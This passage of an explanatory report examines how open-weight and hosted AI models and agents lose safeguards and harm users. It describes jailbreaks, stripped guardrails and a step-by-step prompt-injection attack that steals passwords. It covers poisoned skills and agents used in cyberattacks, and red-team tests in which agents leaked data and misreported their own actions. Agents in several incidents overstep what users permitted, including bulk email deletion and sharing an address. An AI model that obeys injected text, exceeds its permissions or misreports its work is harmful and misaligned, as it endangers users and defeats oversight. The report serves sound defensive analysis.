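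Anyone who has a copy of a model can also change it. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* reported that outsiders have removed the safeguards from downloaded models within minutes, and that altered copies now circulate widely. Unless the developer has built the safeguards to survive such changes, they restrict only people who choose to leave them in place.

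Toh and Jain also conclude that good safety test results for a model are weak evidence about the altered copies made from it. Testers examine one particular model before release, but afterwards other people retrain it, compress it, merge it with other models or connect it to tools, and then upload the new versions for others to change again. The developer may not know that these versions exist. The conclusion applies most clearly to tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. Tests of what it can do should carry over better, since an altered copy usually starts with the same skills, although later training and better tools can add to them.

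Toh and Jain are right that a developer loses all six controls over a downloaded copy. Others may still have some control. The owner of a rented machine can shut down a copy running on it, and the websites an agent visits can refuse its requests.

### How control over hosted models fails

A closed model's weights are also a file, and a thief who copied them would have as much freedom as someone who downloaded K3. The provider could repair its security afterwards but couldn't get the copy back. Even a very large file can be copied quickly. At 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed inside a data centre, a file the size of K3's would take about 21 minutes. The thief would still need the machines to run the model and might keep it secret, so theft wouldn't necessarily put the model in the hands of the public. If the thief published the file, however, the model would be public permanently.

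People can also get harmful help from a hosted model without stealing anything, by jailbreaking it, which means wording requests so that the safeguards miss them. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of harmful requests. Outside testers in a bug bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws, spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. But Anthropic acknowledged at launch that AISI had made progress towards one in a brief initial trial. In its June statement, Anthropic said that every safeguard in the industry is open to narrow jailbreaks, and that testers will probably find universal ones eventually.

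Anthropic sets Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past them reaches only more harmless material. Anthropic believes that the jailbreaks reported by the end of June all reached only such material. At launch, the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The rate may be much higher for people who work in biology or computer security, who also have the most legitimate reasons to ask about these subjects.

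An imperfect filter is still useful when the provider can see who is testing it. If a filter stops a certain request 99% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone would need about 69 attempts to have an even chance of getting through. The real number could be much smaller, because people learn from failed attempts. On a hosted model, the provider can easily notice dozens of blocked attempts from one account and close the account before an attempt succeeds. If the same filter came with a downloaded model, the model's owner could keep trying without anyone knowing, or simply run the model without the filter.

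Hosted control therefore depends on the provider checking its records and acting on them. A provider that keeps no records, or has too few staff to read the warnings, has much less control than the table suggests.

### How a copy ages

A downloaded model stays as it was when it was downloaded. It doesn't know about events, prices or software from after its training data ends. It also keeps flaws that the developer has fixed in newer versions, including ones that put its own user at risk, such as a tendency to follow instructions hidden in a web page. Users of hosted models get improvements with little or no effort. For example, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and cut the price from $10 to $8 per million tokens read and from $50 to $40 per million written, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

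The owner of a copy can make up for some of this. A harness with web search gives an old model current facts, a new skill can give it instructions for using a new program, and further training can change the model. But the owner has to do this work or find someone who has already done it, and many people who install an agent will never update it.

Some owners want a model that doesn't change. A small business that has tested its invoicing agent on one model may not want the provider to replace that model. If the business runs its own copy, nobody can cut it off as Anthropic cut off its customers in June. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, raised the issue of technological sovereignty after that shutdown, which also affected customers in Britain, am.ee reported.

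A copied model becomes less dangerous as it ages, but how much less depends on its use. A model that finds flaws in the software of 2026 becomes less useful to an attacker as people repair those flaws, although many machines will keep running old software for years. A model that writes convincing messages to strangers probably loses much less of its usefulness, because people don't become harder to deceive nearly as fast as software gets repaired.

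## How agents harm their own users: mistakes, permissions and hijacking

Even without an attacker, an agent can harm its user by doing something the user has allowed but doesn't want. How often this happens depends partly on how the user gives permission. With one-time approval, the harness shows the user the action the model has proposed and waits for an answer. With standing approval, the user agrees once to a class of actions, such as sending messages from a Marketplace account, and the harness then carries them out without asking again.

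### Why permission often fails to protect people

One-time approval protects only people who read the prompts, and they soon have little reason to. Suppose an agent takes ten consequential actions a day, such as sending a message or making a purchase, and one action in 100,000 is seriously wrong. A user who approved each action separately would see a seriously wrong one about once every 27 years. Agents make minor mistakes much more often, which gives people some reason to stay alert, but most prompts are still routine. Many users will probably end up approving by habit or turning the prompts off.

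Standing approval removes the interruptions, but the user has to decide in advance about messages that nobody has written yet. A permission covers a type of action, but whether the user would want a particular action depends on who is asking, when, and what has happened since the permission was given. Sharing a pickup address is sensible once the seller has agreed on a price and will be at home, but the same permission would let the agent send it to a stranger late at night while the seller is out.

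A series of authorised actions can also be harmful even when each one looks fine. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) gives the example of a $4,800 bank transfer, which may be normal. Five in a row to the same destination total $24,000 and may be a way of hiding one large payment. A harness that checks each transfer separately would approve all five.

### Agents that did more than their users wanted

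Engadget reports that in the keyboard sale described earlier, Matt Robb's standing approval let Muse send his address to everyone who made an offer, not only to the buyer who came to his home. After his posts about it spread, Meta contacted him and explained that Muse had shared the address because of the permission he had given. Robb accepted the explanation.

The setting explains only part of what went wrong. According to TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*, Muse later told Robb that its automatic reply had said he was at home, although it couldn't verify this. For another item, Muse appeared to suggest that he would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set. KSL reports that Meta acknowledged this pricing error without further comment. If Muse had prompted Robb before each message, he might have caught both mistakes, but only by reading closely.

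Users and makers can also disagree about whether the user gave permission. Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., found that Muse's Mac app had copied his text messages, although he believed he had refused it access. Meta replied that users have to turn on both an Apple setting called Full Disk Access and a Messages connector in Muse. Aten is sure he did neither, and says the design is bad even if he did it by accident. Outsiders can't tell which account is right. On 2 October, Apple announced new controls for Macs because agents were getting broad access without users' full understanding, though it named no particular agent.

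OpenClaw has caused similar trouble. Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, first used it to send himself a news digest every morning. After he gave it access to iMessage, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed other contacts, Bloomberg reported. Boyd decided the program was dangerous and wrote his own security fixes for it.

AFP reported in February 2026 that Jack Luo, a computer science student in California, had set up an OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do and to join websites built for agents. He later found that it had opened a profile for him on a dating site called MoltMatch and was screening possible matches. Luo said he hadn't asked for this and that the profile didn't describe him accurately. His instruction was broad enough to cover joining a dating site, though he had never thought of one.

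Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, told Bloomberg that it was unfinished and meant for "tech savvy people" who understand the risks of language models. He blamed the main security breaches on users who hadn't read the guidelines, and rejected the criticism that he had released it too early, saying he had developed it in public from the start. His warning was fair, but technical skill didn't protect Boyd, a software engineer, or Luo, a computer science student.

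Even experts in AI safety can lose control of their agents. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her email in bulk anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it, according to Krebs on Security (2026).

Yue's instruction was only text for the model, which usually follows such instructions but may not. OpenClaw also compresses the older parts of a long session to make room for new text, and an instruction can get lost. A rule in the harness is much more reliable, because the harness can block all deletions until the user presses a button, whatever the model outputs. People who set up an agent may not realise that a rule typed into the chat protects them much less than a setting does.

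### What a small error rate adds up to

These stories show what can happen but not how often. The following calculation is an illustration, and only its first number, Sensor Tower's estimate of 2.5 million daily Muse users, comes from data. Suppose each user's agent takes ten consequential actions a day, and one action in 100,000 is a serious error, such as giving a stranger an address or deleting files that have no backup:

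2.5 million users × 10 actions ÷ 100,000 = 250 serious errors a day

The result depends directly on the assumed error rate, which could easily be ten times too high or too low.

| Assumed rate of serious errors | Errors per day | Errors per year | One user's chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 actions | 2,500 | about 910,000 | 31% |
| 1 in 100,000 actions | 250 | about 91,000 | 3.6% |
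| 1 in 1,000,000 actions | 25 | about 9,100 | 0.4% |

At the middle rate, there would be about 7,500 serious errors a month, with hundreds of people harmed every day. Most people could still use an agent for years without a serious error and reasonably recommend it to friends. The press has reported only a few such cases involving Muse. Either the true rate is much lower or most people who suffer such an error never tell a journalist, and the public data don't show which.

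The calculation also assumes that errors are accidental and independent, but an attacker can cause many at once by putting the same text where thousands of agents will read it.

### How a stranger's text can take over an agent

Prompt injection works because a model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text. The software around the model can label web pages as outside material, and developers train models to ignore instructions found there, but the model has no completely reliable way to tell which instructions it should follow. If someone hides an instruction in a web page, an email or a document, the model may follow it as if the user had written it.

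Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Clawed and Dangerous*, describe a hypothetical attack on a programmer who uses OpenClaw. It would go roughly like this:

1. The programmer gives the agent access to a project and asks it to summarise recent bug reports. The agent runs with the programmer's own rights, so it can also read other files on the computer, including one that holds passwords for a cloud service.
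2. The agent fetches the reports. A stranger wrote one of them and hid instructions in it.
3. The harness adds the report to the model's input, and the model treats the hidden instructions as part of its task.
4. The model's output names a new action, which is to read the password file. The harness carries it out because the programmer's rights allow it.
5. Further actions send the passwords to the stranger and delete the project's history.
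6. The log shows a series of ordinary, permitted actions.

The theft is possible only if the agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The deletion in step 5 requires only untrusted content and permission to delete files, so an agent that can't send anything out can still do a lot of damage.

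Many personal agents have the whole trifecta as soon as their user connects an email account, because the mailbox holds private data, anyone who knows the address can put text in it, and the agent can send mail from it. Kasimir Schulz of the security company HiddenLayer told Bloomberg that OpenClaw has all three features. Steinberger was also right to describe prompt injection as a problem for the whole industry.

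An injection can persist because OpenClaw agents can edit the files that hold their long-term memory and operating instructions. If injected text gets into one of those files, the user has to find and remove it there as well as delete the malicious email.

In January 2026, an attacker used prompt injection against the makers of Cline, a coding assistant, who used an AI system to sort incoming reports. Any GitHub user could trigger the system by filing a report, and the attacker filed one whose title contained an instruction to install a package. According to the security firm grith.ai, the attacker then exploited several more flaws to get a malicious package into an official Cline update. Krebs on Security reports that, as a result, OpenClaw was installed with full system access on thousands of computers without their owners' consent.

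An attacker can also take over an agent without an injection. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, quickly searched the internet and found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to anyone. Through such a page, an outsider could read the agent's stored passwords and months of private messages. The outsider could also change what the user saw, for example by hiding a warning, so approval prompts would offer the user little protection.

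### How agents fared in controlled tests

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of agents like these. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six OpenClaw agents, four running on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two on the hosted model Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had their own email accounts, file storage and access to a chat server. They could also run any command on their own virtual machines and edit their own instructions. The researchers documented eleven cases of failure, including at least ten significant security breaches.

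In many of these cases, people who didn't own the agents openly asked them for things, and the agents complied with most requests that didn't look harmful. One researcher claimed to be in a hurry and asked an agent called Ash for a table of recent emails. Ash returned 124 records with senders and subjects, and most of the records had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the text of the messages, Ash gave him nine unrelated emails.

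Another agent, Jarvis, refused a direct request for a social security number that the researchers had planted in an email. When asked for the full email, it disclosed the number along with bank and medical details. The refusal seems to have depended more on the wording of the request than on the contents of the answer. If so, this kind of safeguard fails against anyone who asks for the whole message.

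In a third case, a researcher emailed Ash a secret and then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails, so it proposed resetting its whole email set-up. It twice asked for confirmation from the researcher instead of its owner. The researcher agreed both times, and Ash lost access to its mail. It then reported that the secret was gone, although the message was still in the mailbox on the email provider's website. Its owner therefore could not have relied on either the confirmation requests or the agent's report.

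*Governing What You Cannot Observe* summarises some of the other cases. Agents got stuck in a loop for nine days, and one accepted a false identity, which led to a complete takeover of the system.

The agents resisted attacks in five other cases: they recognised a malicious message broadcast to several agents, refused to help fake an email's sender, declined to tamper with data, rejected an attempt at manipulation and kept their configuration files private. Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses and did not try to estimate how often agents fail. Their agents had broader powers than a careful owner would grant and ran on an early version of OpenClaw. The study is good evidence that these failures can happen with both hosted and open-weight models, but it can't show which kind is safer.

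The available figures also don't show how likely an injection is to succeed against an ordinary user's agent. Marín and Chaudhary cite an earlier study that found indirect prompt injection, the kind hidden in material an agent reads, in over 73% of the deployed systems it evaluated. That figure presumably counts vulnerable systems, so it doesn't measure the chance that one attempt will work. Chen and colleagues reviewed 50 papers and report that injection attacks can succeed at high rates, but 37 of those papers were preprints that had not yet been peer reviewed.

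Defences sometimes work in real attacks too. Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems, describes a 2026 campaign in which an attacker's agent targeted popular software projects. Claude Code detected one injected instruction and refused it within 82 seconds. But that refusal didn't protect people from a malicious add-on the attacker published later in the campaign. Once on a victim's computer, the add-on started the coding assistants there with the loosest permissions and told them to collect passwords and keys.

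Even a low success rate can be worthwhile for an attacker who doesn't care who the victims are. If a million agents read the same malicious text and it works on one in a thousand, the attacker gets 1,000 victims. Reaching more agents may take almost no extra effort when the text is on a popular website.

### Poisoned skills

A malicious skill can harm users more directly than a web page can, because users install it on purpose and the agent is supposed to follow its instructions. The attacker therefore doesn't need to confuse the model about whose instructions to follow. Any code in the skill runs with whatever permissions the agent has.

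Malicious skills appeared within weeks of OpenClaw's rise. In early February 2026, the researcher Paul McCarty found 386 of them on ClawHub, the main site for OpenClaw skills, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw*. They were disguised as cryptocurrency trading tools and got users to run commands that stole passwords and wallet keys. Skills from one account, hightower6eu, had almost 7,000 downloads. McCarty said he contacted the project several times and that Steinberger replied that he was too busy to deal with it.

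The security company Acronis later counted more than 575 malicious OpenClaw skills, which carried password stealers, cryptocurrency miners and other malware for Windows and macOS. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* covered the Acronis report in November 2026. SecuriTricks' *Poisoning the well* (2026) had given the same figure in May, so it doesn't show a new wave of attacks in the autumn.

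Two accounts published 93% of the 575 malicious skills. According to Cyber Security News' *Hackers Leveraged Hugging Face and ClawHub With 575+ Malicious Skills*, hightower6eu published 334 and another account published 199. Banning both accounts early would have stopped most of this campaign, at least until the attackers opened new ones.

Other counts vary widely because researchers looked at different things. The security company Antiy counted 1,184 malicious skills, according to SC Media's *Massive OpenClaw supply chain attack floods OpenClaw with malicious skills*. Snyk, which sells security tools, scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub and another directory, skills.sh, and found a critical security problem in 534 of them, or 13.4%. Those 534 include skills whose authors had carelessly exposed passwords, not just malicious ones. The counts can't be added together because the same skills probably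 appear in several of them. Hightower6eu, for example, appears in both McCarty's count and Acronis's.

Some malicious skills trick the user directly, while others manipulate the agent. SecurityWeek reports that the attacks Acronis found relied on tricking people into downloading malicious files. Trend Micro found 39 skills that got OpenClaw to install a fake tool and used the agent as a trusted go-between to deceive its user. People who would ignore a stranger's request to run a command may comply when the request comes from their own agent.

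Agents can also find malicious skills on their own. The Hacker News (2026) describes a campaign called FakeGit, which used about 7,600 malicious projects on GitHub. About 800 of them posed as skills or as MCP servers, programs that give agents extra tools through a shared standard. The security firm Island tested Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT and found that all three could find the malicious projects when searching for a skill, without anyone giving them a link. If an agent has permission to install what it finds, it may choose and install one of these projects without the user seeing the choice.

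In a later campaign called TrojanPony, a GitHub account published "improved" versions of popular Claude Code skills in late July. They kept the original features but also installed a hidden Windows program that steals passwords. The account has since disappeared, but 413 copies of its projects were still online in late November, according to Clubic's *De faux plugins pour Claude Code volent des mots de passe*, which cites an investigation by the security company AIR.

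AIR found 487 malicious projects connected with TrojanPony. Infobae's *Alertan sobre plugins falsos de Claude Code que esconden troyanos* (2026) points out that this is not the number of infected computers or victims. Some copies may never have been installed, and a single popular one could have infected thousands of people.

### What each defence prevents and costs

No single defence deals with mistakes, injections and malicious skills at once. Research on defences is uneven. The review by Chen and colleagues included 12 papers that proposed defences but only two about running agents safely from day to day. It found the field weak on revoking permissions and protecting an agent's memory.

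#### Isolation

Isolation means running an agent on a separate or virtual machine, with limits on what it can connect to. It can prevent a malicious skill from reaching the rest of the user's computer. If a victim of TrojanPony had run the fake skill on an isolated machine with no passwords on it, the program would have had little to steal.

Isolating an agent doesn't protect anything the user connects to it. Shapira and colleagues ran every agent on its own virtual machine, and the agents still gave away private emails because the mailboxes were connected. An isolated agent that can send messages can still embarrass its owner or give out an address.

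Isolating an agent also takes work. James Wilson, a technology editor with a background in software and networks, told Krebs on Security that he wouldn't be comfortable using these agents without a virtual machine, a separate network and strict firewall rules. He thinks many people just install them on their laptops. Hosted products such as Muse provide isolation automatically, but the user has to trust the company with the data inside.

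#### Narrow permissions

Narrow permissions limit the damage from both errors and attacks. An agent that can read a mailbox but can't send or delete anything could not have flooded Boyd's contacts or emptied Yue's inbox. A user can also avoid the trifecta by using one agent that can read private files but can't access the internet, and another that can browse but can't read private files.

Narrow permissions make an agent less useful. An agent can't sell a keyboard without replying to strangers, and someone who has to copy information between two agents loses some of the convenience they wanted. Narrow permissions also don't prevent harm that builds up over a series of allowed actions. For example, a limit of $5,000 per transfer would miss five transfers of $4,800, which a limit on total weekly spending would catch.

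Permissions work best when the user sets them before the agent sees anything. A user can disconnect an account later, but there is "no taking back" data the agent has already read, Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told the Associated Press (*He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Connecting a mailbox can also expose messages from people who never agreed to share them with the agent.

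#### Confirmation

Confirmation requests can stop almost any unwanted action if the harness enforces them and the right person reads them. The harness did not enforce confirmation for Yue's agent, and Ash asked someone other than its owner. A useful prompt shows the recipient, message and price, because a general question such as "Allow Muse to reply?" doesn't tell users what they would be approving.

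If agents asked about everything, the 2.5 million users in the illustration above would face 25 million prompts a day. At five seconds each, they would spend about 35,000 hours a day answering them. If they read carefully enough to catch 90% of the serious errors, they would prevent 225 of the 250, spending about 150 hours for each error prevented. If they approved by habit and caught only 10%, they would prevent 25.

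Agents should probably ask permission only for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending an address, deleting files or paying someone new. If a tenth of actions carried most of the risk, users would see one prompt a day instead of ten and might read it. This works only if the harness sorts actions correctly, and an ordinary reply to a buyer can look low-risk even when its template contains an address.

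#### Vetting

Vetting means checking a skill before people install it. It catches known malware and crude tricks with little effort, and every user of a site benefits from one check. ClawHub added two scanners after the attacks of early 2026. Between February and May, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills there that the scanners had not blocked. OpenClaw banned the accounts responsible after Unit 42 reported them.

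A clean scan can also give people false confidence. One of the fake TrojanPony skills was still listed on skills.sh in late November with passes from three security scanners. The security firm Trail of Bits had bypassed all three in June using simple techniques. The attacker's projects also had 2,482 stars on GitHub, and AIR believes the attacker bought most of them.

Another weakness of scanners is that they check only the files an author submits. A skill can pass while linking to an outside page, which the author can change afterwards. AIR demonstrated this with its own fake skill. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* says the method is sound, but nobody has independently confirmed AIR's claim to have reached 26,000 agents. Blocking all outside links would prevent this attack but also break many legitimate skills that need current information.

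Users can reduce the risk by installing few skills and getting them from the original author's page. Clubic advises anyone who has already installed one of the TrojanPony fakes to disconnect the computer, reinstall Windows and then use a different machine to change every password and access key used on the affected computer.

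## Deliberate misuse by individuals and small groups

In the cases of deliberate misuse reported up to November 2026, agents mostly helped people who already knew how to break into computers do it faster and against more targets. There is less evidence that agents let complete beginners do serious harm, and the best experiment on that question used models from mid-2025.

### What an agent adds to a wrongdoer's means

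An agent can supply skills that its operator lacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

An agent also supplies labour. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a typical sequence in which Claude worked on a target for one to four hours and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next stage. At ten minutes per target, one person could supervise 48 such sequences in an eight-hour day.

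Agents keep working when a person would sleep or give up. A Chinese-speaking group that included two computer science undergraduates used agents to search for software flaws around the clock, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). One of the group's workflows found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. An operator can also run many agents at once. A Russian-speaking criminal found a method that worked on one AI company and used variations of it to attack about thirty in four days.

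These advantages can enable novices to do harmful things they couldn't do before, or let experts do them more often. Suppose 100 skilled attackers each make ten attempts a year. If an agent lets each of them make 50, the total rises from 1,000 to 5,000 with no new attackers. An experiment on novices would not detect this increase.

Experts can also get more out of an unreliable model because they notice its mistakes. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude's results sometimes included supposedly stolen passwords that didn't work, or public information presented as an important discovery, so the operators had to check the results. A beginner can check some things too, such as whether a password works, but would find it much harder to judge whether a long plan makes sense.

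Much of the evidence is about experts. According to the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5, state-affiliated Chinese groups more than doubled their attacks after they began giving routine work to AI (NDTV, *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*). The groups may also have grown or received new orders in the same period, so AI may not have caused the whole increase.

Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that "orchestration", not technical skill, now separates high-risk users from low-risk ones. The most common use was making attack tools, which 67.3% of the accounts did, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The sample includes only people whom Anthropic caught. Orchestration also takes skill, but users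 can copy a harness that can do much of it.

### How to calculate marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. The harm from one kind of misuse over a year is the number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the average damage from a success. So:

marginal risk = (attempts × success rate × damage) with the release − (attempts × success rate × damage) without it

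In this invented example, people make 1,000 attempts a year without a model and 1% succeed. With the model, they make 5,000 attempts and 1.5% succeed. The middle rows change one number at a time.

| Attempts | Success rate | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1.5% | 15 |
| 5,000 | 1% | 50 |
| 5,000 | 1.5% | 75 |

The release adds 65 successes. The extra attempts alone would add 40, and the better success rate alone would add 5. The other 20 arise because the extra attempts also succeed more often. The number of victims rises 7.5-fold, but a test that measured only how much the model helps with a single attempt would show a 1.5-fold improvement.

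The damage per victim can also change. If every victim loses $10,000, the yearly total rises from $100,000 to $750,000, and the marginal risk is $650,000. But Anthropic expects cheaper attacks to make it worthwhile for criminals to target people with less to steal. If the 65 additional victims lose only $2,000 each, the marginal risk is $130,000, and it falls on people whom attackers used to leave alone.

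The answer also depends on what the new release is compared with. A policy brief summarised in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) recommends comparing an open-weight model with closed models or with older technology. If a hosted model already allowed 3,000 attempts at a success rate of 1.3%, there would be 39 successes without the new release. The release would then add 36 successes instead of 65.

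### The marginal-risk argument and its critics

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that people who warned about open-weight models had mostly failed to make this comparison. For example, an open-weight model that gives accurate information about a dangerous pathogen adds little risk if the same information is already on the internet.

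They proposed that an analysis of any kind of misuse should:

1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Give evidence of what open-weight models add.
5. Consider how easily new or improved defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

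They applied these steps to seven earlier studies, on subjects such as scams, disinformation and biological weapons, and found six of them incomplete. They noted that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't show on its own that open-weight models have made society less safe.

In their own two analyses, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had used automated tools for years and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had already made such images with Photoshop, and one Telegram bot using older techniques had produced more than 100,000 such images of women. But an open-weight image model can be tuned to depict a particular person, and non-experts can then use the tuned version. Many of these models run on an ordinary laptop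 or phone, which makes it impractical to stop their spread.

The conclusion about software flaws is out of date. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search for flaws with open-weight models. TeamT5 has since reported that a group used DeepSeek to write code for exploiting flaws. The paper's conclusion was conditional on two assumptions, that defenders would keep their better access to the tools and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. The method still works, but someone has to repeat the analysis as models improve.

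A more serious objection is that the baseline changes with each release. Suppose there are 10 successful attacks at first, and each of five successive releases raises the number by 10%. The total rises to about 16, but no single release adds more than 1.5, so each looks nearly harmless compared with the one before. Comparing every release with the level at a fixed date would reveal the cumulative rise, but not what any one developer should do about it. Each developer can truthfully say that withholding its own model would change little while similar ones are available.

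People also disagree about who has to supply the evidence. Convincing evidence of marginal risk may appear only after people have misused a model, when its developer can no longer recall the weights. This is a strong reason not to treat missing evidence as reassurance, especially when a single case of misuse could cause enormous damage. But almost no general-purpose technology could meet a demand for proof that nobody will misuse it. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework covers only known kinds of harm and doesn't weigh those harms against the benefits of a release.

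### Attacks that used hosted models

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers used Claude Code with Anthropic's hosted models. They told Claude they worked for security firms testing defences, and gave it small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. It estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

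Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, but its report doesn't give the evidence for the state's involvement. The estimate of Claude's share of the work is better supported, because Anthropic could see the requests. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them. The attackers relied mostly on free, widely available security tools and wrote their own software mainly to connect them to Claude, so a smaller group could probably build something similar.

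Smaller groups have since run comparable operations. In its 2026 report, Anthropic describes several criminals it suspects of links to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One of them broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with agents doing nearly all the work. In another operation, the attackers started with a single stolen access token and had full control of the victim's cloud systems about three hours later.

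Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to these attacks, but some of the criminals had also stolen access keys from Anthropic's customers. A banned user with a stolen key can keep using Anthropic's models at the customer's expense, and the activity looks like the customer's own.

These cases can't show how common such misuse is, because Anthropic chose them for being notable or new. It said they "aren't typical misuse", in a passage quoted in an Associated Press story on WDBO's website. A human directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, so the most automated attacks were not always the worst.

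### Attacks that used copied harnesses

In October 2026 a group used a copied harness called ARTEX to attack more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. The security company CrowdStrike, which calls the group Vapor Panda, links it to China. The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms companies and American defence and semiconductor firms. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that the harness ran mainly on DeepSeek, with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. It is unclear from published accounts whether the group downloaded DeepSeek's model or used it through a hosted service.

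Estimates of how many targets were compromised differ greatly. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers were active inside the systems of nine organisations, under 5% of the targets. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), the company also said that about 140, or 70%, had probably or certainly been compromised, but this figure includes intrusions in which it has only moderate confidence.

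The operator still made important decisions. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that recovered transcripts show instructions in Chinese at decision points. The biggest change was in how much work one operator could direct. A CrowdStrike executive said that a person working by hand typically sends up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* reports that CrowdStrike expects such tools to let "small teams" attack many targets at once.

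The group may have spent very little on the model. In one intrusion, the planning agents alone read about 1.4 billion tokens. At the rates in AISI's tests, described earlier, that many tokens would cost about $17 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $1,200 with Claude Opus 4.6. The group may have used another DeepSeek model or paid a different price, but a cost near $17 would hardly limit the number of attempts.

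A lone person may have used the same harness against financial companies in South Korea. This is one of the more relevant cases here, but also one of the least certain. CrowdStrike's *Counter Adversary Operations* page describes the attacker as unknown and says the campaign ended in data theft. iTnews adds that CrowdStrike thought the likely culprit was one person in China, not a confirmed state group.

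ARTEX's developer withdrew the original code in October because people were misusing it, but copies and a commercial edition continued to circulate. By then, Google's security researchers had seen several groups use ARTEX, including extortion gangs. One of them, Rohit Nambiar, called the Vapor Panda campaign a warning shot from unsophisticated attackers, which is hard to reconcile with CrowdStrike's description of a nation-state group. He also said there was no evidence yet of hacking without a human in control.

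Acronis, the security company that counted malicious OpenClaw skills, found a closer match for the picture of a powerful individual. According to Help Net Security, one operator connected more than ten AI models to hacking tools and assigned them work through the messaging apps WeChat and LINE. The operation targeted emergency services and government systems in Taiwan and universities in Thailand, and collected telephone data in Mexico. Reusable instructions carried methods and details about targets from one campaign to the next. The published summary doesn't name the operator or the models, so it isn't clear whether the models were hosted or open-weight. It also isn't clear how many of the targets were breached.

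In a smaller campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America, the attackers broke in by hand and brought in an agent two weeks later. Within three to four days, the agent's work gave them control of the main administrator accounts. Skilled attackers can thus do part of a job themselves and use an agent for the parts it does well. Kaspersky, the security company that investigated, found signs of a Chinese-speaking operator but did not link the campaign to a known group.

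CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by agents in September and 126 in October by the time it published its findings. Some of the increase may be due to investigators learning what to look for. In its annual report, CrowdStrike (2026) also reported an 89% rise in AI-enabled attacks, a broad category that can include attackers who only used a chatbot. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in alarming figures.

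Hackers are drawn to open-weight models because they can run and adjust them locally, Ding and Anderson report in Business Standard. TeamT5's chief analyst says that Chinese hackers prefer DeepSeek because it is fairly capable and has very weak safeguards against hacking. They also want Western models but find the safeguards harder to get around.

Some get around them anyway. TeamT5 found a group using Claude Code inside a Taiwanese technology company's systems, and a small Chinese firm that sells hacking software consulted ChatGPT during an attack on a think tank. Attacks like these would probably have continued in some form without open-weight models, so only part of the harm done with DeepSeek counts towards its marginal risk. The public cases are not enough to estimate how large that part is, because investigators usually learn about misuse of a downloaded model only when they find traces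 on a victim's or an attacker's machine.

### Fraud, harassment and surveillance

Agents are also useful for fraud because it involves a lot of repetitive work. Anthropic has reported that hosted Claude models were involved in a North Korean scheme to obtain jobs fraudulently and in a network of fake dating apps built to defraud their users. In another scheme, Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking criminals sold what they claimed was cheap access to Claude, but they sent customers' requests to a different model and installed software that stole the customers' Anthropic account details.

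Fraud of this kind is probably much more common than the published cases suggest. People who receive a convincing message from a stranger usually can't tell whether a person or an agent wrote it, and police reports rarely record which it was.

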